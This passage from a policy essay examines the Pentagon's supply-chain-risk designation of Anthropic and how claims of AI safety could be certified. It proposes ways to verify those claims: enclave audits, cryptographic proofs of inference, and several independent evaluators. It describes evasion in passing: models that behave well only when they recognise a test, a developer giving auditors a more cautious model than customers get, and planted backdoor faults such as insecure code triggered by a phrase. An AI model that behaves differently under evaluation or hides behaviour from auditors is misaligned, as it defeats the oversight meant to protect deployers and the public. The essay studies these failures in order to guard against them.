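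The written case for it was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, had turned hostile in the press, and might disable or alter Claude during a mission. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot reach or change a model after the military has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

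Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defense procurement law first passed in 2011 | A 2018 supply chain security law |
| Can openly stated limits be a supply chain risk? | No, the law is about covert sabotage | The Department had good grounds to see a risk |
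| Retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract term |
| Fair notice? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott unlawful | Department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work |

The appeals court split two to one. The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation. They thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does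 not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Thayer (2026) defends the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military cannot base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a strong reason to stop buying Claude. The California judge, Rita Lin, agreed that the Department may choose its own supplier.

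It is a much weaker reason for the other measures. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Department's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and other agencies later discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The wider measures therefore look like pressure to win a contract dispute, though the appeals court did not accept that account of the designation it was considering.

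On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

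### Requirements that keep growing

Before the dispute, Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude had the government's highest cloud security authorizations for unclassified work. Those reviews covered the security of the company and its product. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. A supplier could then meet every security requirement and still fail because of its usage policy.

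The July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" is another addition. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that breaks the resulting contract terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time may have to pay for removing its model. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 lets vendors show compliance largely through documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions.

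These criteria go beyond safety. Part of the order is ordinary quality control, since an agency has good reason to reject a model that gives false answers about history. But neutrality is hard to measure, and the order's main example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, which comes from one side of American politics. A later administration could keep the rule and change the example. As long as the rule governs only what agencies buy, a developer can refuse to comply and sell elsewhere. The rule would be far more dangerous if developers had to meet it to get a license to release any model. Registration in China already depends on "core socialist values".

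Requirements can also grow when a private company holds the power. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, for example, was optional but became compulsory for some foreign customers. The US framework for reviewing new models is confidential, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it has widened.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

The same safeguard can work well against one abuse and do nothing about another.

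| Safeguard | Kazakhstan's interception | Exclusion of Russian sites | Ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Exclusion of Claude from military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal mandate | No, the state writes the law | No, sanctions override it | Yes, no statute allowed the ban | Depends on how courts read it |
| Published reasons | No | No, the reasons were public | Helped the court | Helped in one court |
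| Appeal | Unlikely | Too slow for a bank's website | Yes, within about four weeks | Under one law but not the other |
| Second independent certifier | No, one false certificate is enough | Yes, except for sanctioned organizations | No | Perhaps, if its consent were necessary |
| Relying party's right to refuse or accept | Yes, once browser makers acted | Partly, users could install another root | Yes, contractors could ignore the ban | No, the Department was the relying party |

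How much a narrow mandate limits its holder depends on how the courts read it. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as a danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as a limit on the Department, and pointed out that there would be no limit if an official could apply the label to any supplier he found hard to trust. The D.C. Circuit gave the Department much more discretion under the 2018 law.

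Published reasons gave the courts something to test, although they stopped nothing by themselves. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief that it received the formal determination under the 2018 law on March 19, sixteen days after the date on the document. Once the reasons were public, the company could answer the claim about switching Claude off, and the government abandoned that claim. The lawsuits also narrowed the measure. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

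Appeals work best when a court can suspend a decision early. Lin did so on March 26, four weeks after Hegseth's announcement. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic then waited until late September for a judgment and lost. It estimated that the measures, if left in place, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. A smaller developer might not survive long enough to win. A decision can also stay in force after a successful appeal. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company, but left it on the list while the government reconsidered.

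A second certifier protects against exclusion if either one can admit an applicant, as Let's Encrypt did for many Russian sites. But that arrangement makes spying easier, because it adds another source of false certificates. The better rule is that one certifier can admit but two must agree to exclude an applicant. Browsers and buyers would remain free to be stricter for themselves. The Pentagon's regulations contain a similar safeguard, requiring a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Department used one from Michael instead. If two officials would each independently go along with an improper exclusion 20% of the time, both would do so only 4% of the time, though officials who answer to the same secretary are hardly independent.

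The right to refuse was the most effective defense against Kazakhstan, and Article 45 shows why governments want to restrict it. But the Pentagon can invoke the same right, since it relies on Claude in its own operations. It helps to distinguish refusing for oneself from stopping others from accepting. If the Pentagon drops Claude from military systems, it is mostly refusing for itself, but if it forbids a contractor to use Claude in its civilian business, it is clearly stopping someone else from accepting. Browser makers fall somewhere between, since they refuse on behalf of billions of people who rarely know they could decide otherwise.

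### When a certifier is too weak

Any safeguard that slows down abusive refusals also slows down justified ones. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application would take effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly objected that the evidence of safety was incomplete, despite the company's complaints. She could not have proved that the drug harmed unborn children, because nobody yet knew that it did. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. If certifiers had to prove danger before refusing, the drug would have been approved. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, certified the 737 MAX with a design flaw that contributed to two fatal crashes.

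The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned similarly about Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, which could kill soldiers.

This is a good argument for letting certifiers refuse quickly and on incomplete evidence, but not for letting a refusal stand without review. A certifier could be allowed to suspend a model or an auditor at once, with the suspension lapsing after 30 days unless an independent body confirmed it. Under such a rule, Google could still have blocked eMudhra's weak keys at once, and Kelsey could have kept thalidomide off the market by showing a reviewer the gaps in the evidence. A company that had only annoyed an official would lose a month instead of most of a year. The rule would fail if the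 confirming body deferred to the certifier, which is a real risk wherever the certifier cites secret intelligence.

### A record of refusals

Nobody knows how common abuse is, because the known cases are the ones that made the news. The table above includes six certificate authorities that browser makers removed, and none looks like a victim of abuse. The six are not a random sample, but even if they were, finding no abuse among them would be consistent with abuse in up to 39% of removals, at 95% confidence.

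A useful record would list every refusal, suspension and withdrawal, with its date, the rule the certifier cited, who asked for the decision and how any appeal ended. It would also list approvals of comparable applicants, since the best sign of abuse is that a certifier punished one company for something it tolerated in others. The public version could replace secret evidence with a hash, so that a court or inspector could later check that nobody had changed the evidence.

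Counting successful appeals would not be enough. If 50 of 1,000 refusals were abusive but only ten of those companies appealed and won, the record would suggest a rate of 1% when the true rate was 5%. Some companies will also give in before any refusal, as Anthropic could have done in February 2026, and those cases would leave no entry unless certifiers had to log their demands as well. Independent reviewers should therefore examine a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody contested. If they looked at *n* and found no abuse, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below roughly

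3 / *n*

so 300 clean cases would put it under 1%. AI certifiers may take years to refuse that many applicants, which is a reason to start the record with the first one.

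## Do designs that work for website certificates work for claims of AI safety?

To decide whether refusing to issue a certificate was abusive, a reviewer has to know whether the certificate would have been true. Checking this usually takes seconds for a website certificate, but people may dispute for years whether an AI model is safe. The designs that protect websites can settle only part of that dispute.

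### Who would notice a false certificate

Before Let's Encrypt certifies a website, it can ask the applicant to put a random code at the web address, and then check that the code is there. The check has a clear yes-or-no result, and the system works partly because the certificate promises little more than that the applicant controls the address. A fraudster who registers an address that looks like a bank's can still get a genuine certificate for it.

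If an authority issues a website's certificate to the wrong party, the site's real owner can recognize the mistake immediately. Google knew, without needing an expert, that it had not asked Symantec for a certificate. The owner also wants the false certificate revoked, because it puts the site's visitors at risk.

For the claim "this model is safe," nobody is both well placed to spot a false certificate and motivated to expose it. The developer knows the model best but gains from a false certificate. The people who would suffer, such as victims of a cyberattack that the model made possible, may never have heard of the model and would learn of the mistake from the attack.

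Models also change more often than websites change owners. A developer may retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools within weeks. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if users discover a way around its safeguards. A regulator could make safety certificates expire after 47 days, as website certificates soon will, but a thorough evaluation can take longer than that.

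### One sentence, five claims

Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its model is safe to deploy. That statement contains at least five claims, some much easier to check than others.

| Claim | Who can check it | Cost of checking | Trust anchor that fits | What a false statement looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These are the weights that the auditor tested | Anyone with the files | Minutes of computing | The developer's signing key, with a public log | The auditor received a more cautious version than customers did |
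| The auditor ran these tests | Anyone who accepts the hardware vendor's key | Perhaps 5 to 50 times the computing cost of an ordinary test | One or more hardware vendors | The auditor skipped half the questions |
| These were the results | The same people, or a second auditor who repeats the tests | The same, or the price of a second audit | Hardware vendors, with a log of every run | The developer published the best of ten runs |
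| The same model is running here | The hospital | Little for attestation, much more for a full proof | A hardware vendor, or published mathematics | The cloud company runs a smaller, cheaper model |
| The results justify release | Nobody conclusively | Months of expert work | Several evaluators, and a body that the public can hold to account | An honest judgment that turns out to be wrong |

The methods for websites suit the claim about the weights well. Hashing a one-terabyte model at a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, and everyone who does it gets the same result. A developer can also recognize a false log entry under its own name, as a website owner can.

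### Tests inside a sealed computer

A developer may worry that an auditor will leak its model's weights, and the auditor may worry that the developer will train the model on the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to keep both the weights and the questions secret by running the test in an enclave, a part of a server that even the server's owner cannot look into.

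1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts up from published software and creates a fresh key. Both sides check a report of this, signed with the hardware vendor's key.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score. A signed statement in a public log links the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
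5. The hospital later connects to an enclave that has loaded a model with the same hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to that model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 500 prompts from each of three tests of general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversation. Amazon's enclaves ran the model on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, so it produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Running it in an enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of running the model on ordinary processors without an enclave.

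Most of the extra cost therefore came from the slow processors, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the total to as little as five times the normal cost. At that rate, a test that normally uses $1,000 of computing would cost $5,000, which is small compared with an auditor's salary.

The model fit into the enclave only after it was compressed. The compressed model got 51% of the knowledge questions right, against 59% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The design can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another. But if the auditor tests only the copy and the hospital uses the original, the hospital is assuming that the two behave alike.

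The trust anchor in this experiment was Amazon's key. An auditor could repeat the test on other vendors' hardware, and each relying party could choose which vendor to believe. However, every enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any vendor's design could expose both.

Accurate attestations can still mislead. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that runs the test ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Logging the start of every run, as suggested earlier for audits, would expose the failed attempts.

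### Proving which model gave an answer

Once the hospital is using the model, the cloud company could save money by secretly switching to a smaller one. Attestation can detect this with little extra computation if the hospital trusts the chip maker, while a zero-knowledge proof can detect it without that trust. The cloud company writes the model's calculation as a set of equations and computes a short proof that its answer satisfies them for one fixed set of weights. Anyone can check the proof, and the weights stay secret.

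Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects current figures. One system needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens of text. Another, DeepProve, proves whole answers at 86 tokens a minute, but for a model with only 270 million parameters.

The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU, which is fast enough for a conversation. As of August 12, it had not said which proof system it uses, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether its proofs could be forged. A hospital that relied on these proofs would have to trust Attestable instead of a chip maker.

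Methods that need less computation check less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to a record of every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, but the customer has to download about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its experiments, the fingerprint caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, without false alarms. Whoever checks the fingerprint has to run their own copy of the model, so the method suits open models best.

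Proofs can also cover some test results. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove how well a model meets its training objective on text that an auditor chooses. For 512 tokens, the proof took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the objective only measures how well the model predicts text, so the proof doesn't show whether the model refuses to help build a weapon.

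A proof also covers only the calculation. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can keep a model's size and structure but choose weights that make it work like a much smaller model, and the proof will still pass. The hospital therefore has to check that the proof refers to the weights that the auditor tested. It should also insist that the certificate cover the filters and instructions around the model, because the cloud company could otherwise run the right weights with the safety filter switched off.

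If the developer later adjusts the model, it could prove that it made only the changes it announced. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Even with this proof, the auditor would still have to test whether the new version was safe.

### Whether the results justify release

The hospital could in principle learn all this without taking the developer's word for it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the scores are good enough, and METR's recent work shows how hard that can be.

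METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. One reason is cost, because METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. If three people at $100 an hour each attempted a 30-hour task, rating it would cost $9,000, and a hundred such tasks would cost $900,000. If the original pace continued, evaluators would need tasks twice as long four months later.

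Tasks that have no checkable answer are even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own staff had to judge the results. The staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

The scores also depend on the analysis. METR (2026) fixed a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a model measured at 30 hours would have a true horizon of 13 or 69 hours.

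The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of these errors don't change the trend, so the measure is still useful for forecasting. They matter more when the measure is used as a pass mark. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could be sure whether a model measured at 30 hours was truly above the limit.

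Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR spent months investigating inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of its investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public version of METR's report showed the company had already crossed it. One of them must be wrong, even if both are honest, and readers cannot easily tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted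 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

These figures measure what AI can do, but safety also depends on how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. In its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found that models were becoming more aware of being evaluated. A model that recognizes a test could behave well only during the test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. The evaluation therefore relied partly on OpenAI's own statements.

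Evaluators can also measure the wrong thing accurately. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important routes to harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. In effect, an assessment has to avoid these failures before its results are worth certifying. The center's example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

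Even with better measurement, deciding whether to release a model would require a choice about values. Suppose everyone agreed that a model would save 2,000 lives a year in hospitals and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that killed millions. Reasonable people could still disagree about releasing it. Evaluators can estimate those numbers, but the choice should belong to a body that the public can hold to account. Signing and logging the decision would prove that this body made it and when.

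### Several evaluators and one mistake

Science handles disputed questions without a root holder, because rival groups publish their results and criticize each other's. AI evaluators could work the same way. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier developers to let in several evaluation organizations and allow them to publish how their conclusions differ. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also sees value in having outside assessors test whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different method.

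If two evaluators favored release and a third explained why it did not, the hospital would learn more than it would from a single certificate. Outsiders who reanalyzed METR's data, for example, confirmed the trend and found reasons to doubt the exact levels. But they all used METR's tasks, so if those tasks are a poor guide to real work, everyone's results are wrong in the same way.

Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a certain danger. If their mistakes are independent, three evaluators will all miss it 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that a third of each evaluator's misses have a common cause, such as a model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them. The chance that all *n* evaluators miss the danger is then

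*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ

where *c* is the 10% chance that the common cause fools everyone, and *m*, about 22%, is each evaluator's chance of missing the danger otherwise. Three evaluators would all miss it 11% of the time, and ten would still miss it 10% of the time. The hospital would gain more from one evaluator with different access or different tests than from seven more of the same kind.

Evaluators who share funders and former colleagues may well overlook the same dangers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members are tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between evaluators and companies. Such ties are a good reason to test for shared mistakes, but they do not show how common those mistakes are.

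### A blind repeat evaluation

The most direct test would have several teams evaluate the same models without seeing each other's results. Each team would get the same access and number of days, and would log a hash of its conclusions before anyone published. Unlike the trial of assigned auditors proposed earlier, which would measure whether commercial pressure biases auditors, this test would measure whether evaluators still make the same mistakes without that pressure.

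The organizers would need to know the right answer in advance for at least some of the tests. They could plant faults in some of the models, such as by training one to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. If two teams each miss 30% of the planted faults and their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same fault about 9% of the time. If both miss it 20% of the time instead, the teams tend to miss the same kinds of faults. A few dozen planted faults would be enough to detect a gap that large.

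The teams could then exchange tests. If a team missed a fault with its own tests but finds it with another team's, the problem was its own tests. If it misses the fault again, the problem is more likely to be how it interprets results.

Each team should also report its estimate of the risk separately from its view on release. If the teams agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident but disagree about releasing it, more testing won't resolve the disagreement, and officials will have to decide. If their estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, they disagree about the evidence, and any certificate should include the full range.

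Planted faults can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so teams could all do well in the trial and still miss others. To allow for this, the organizers could keep each team's forecasts for real models and compare them with what happened after release. For common harms, such as leaked patient records, a year or two might be enough to show which evaluators deserve more trust. But catastrophes are so rare that there would be almost nothing to compare the forecasts with.
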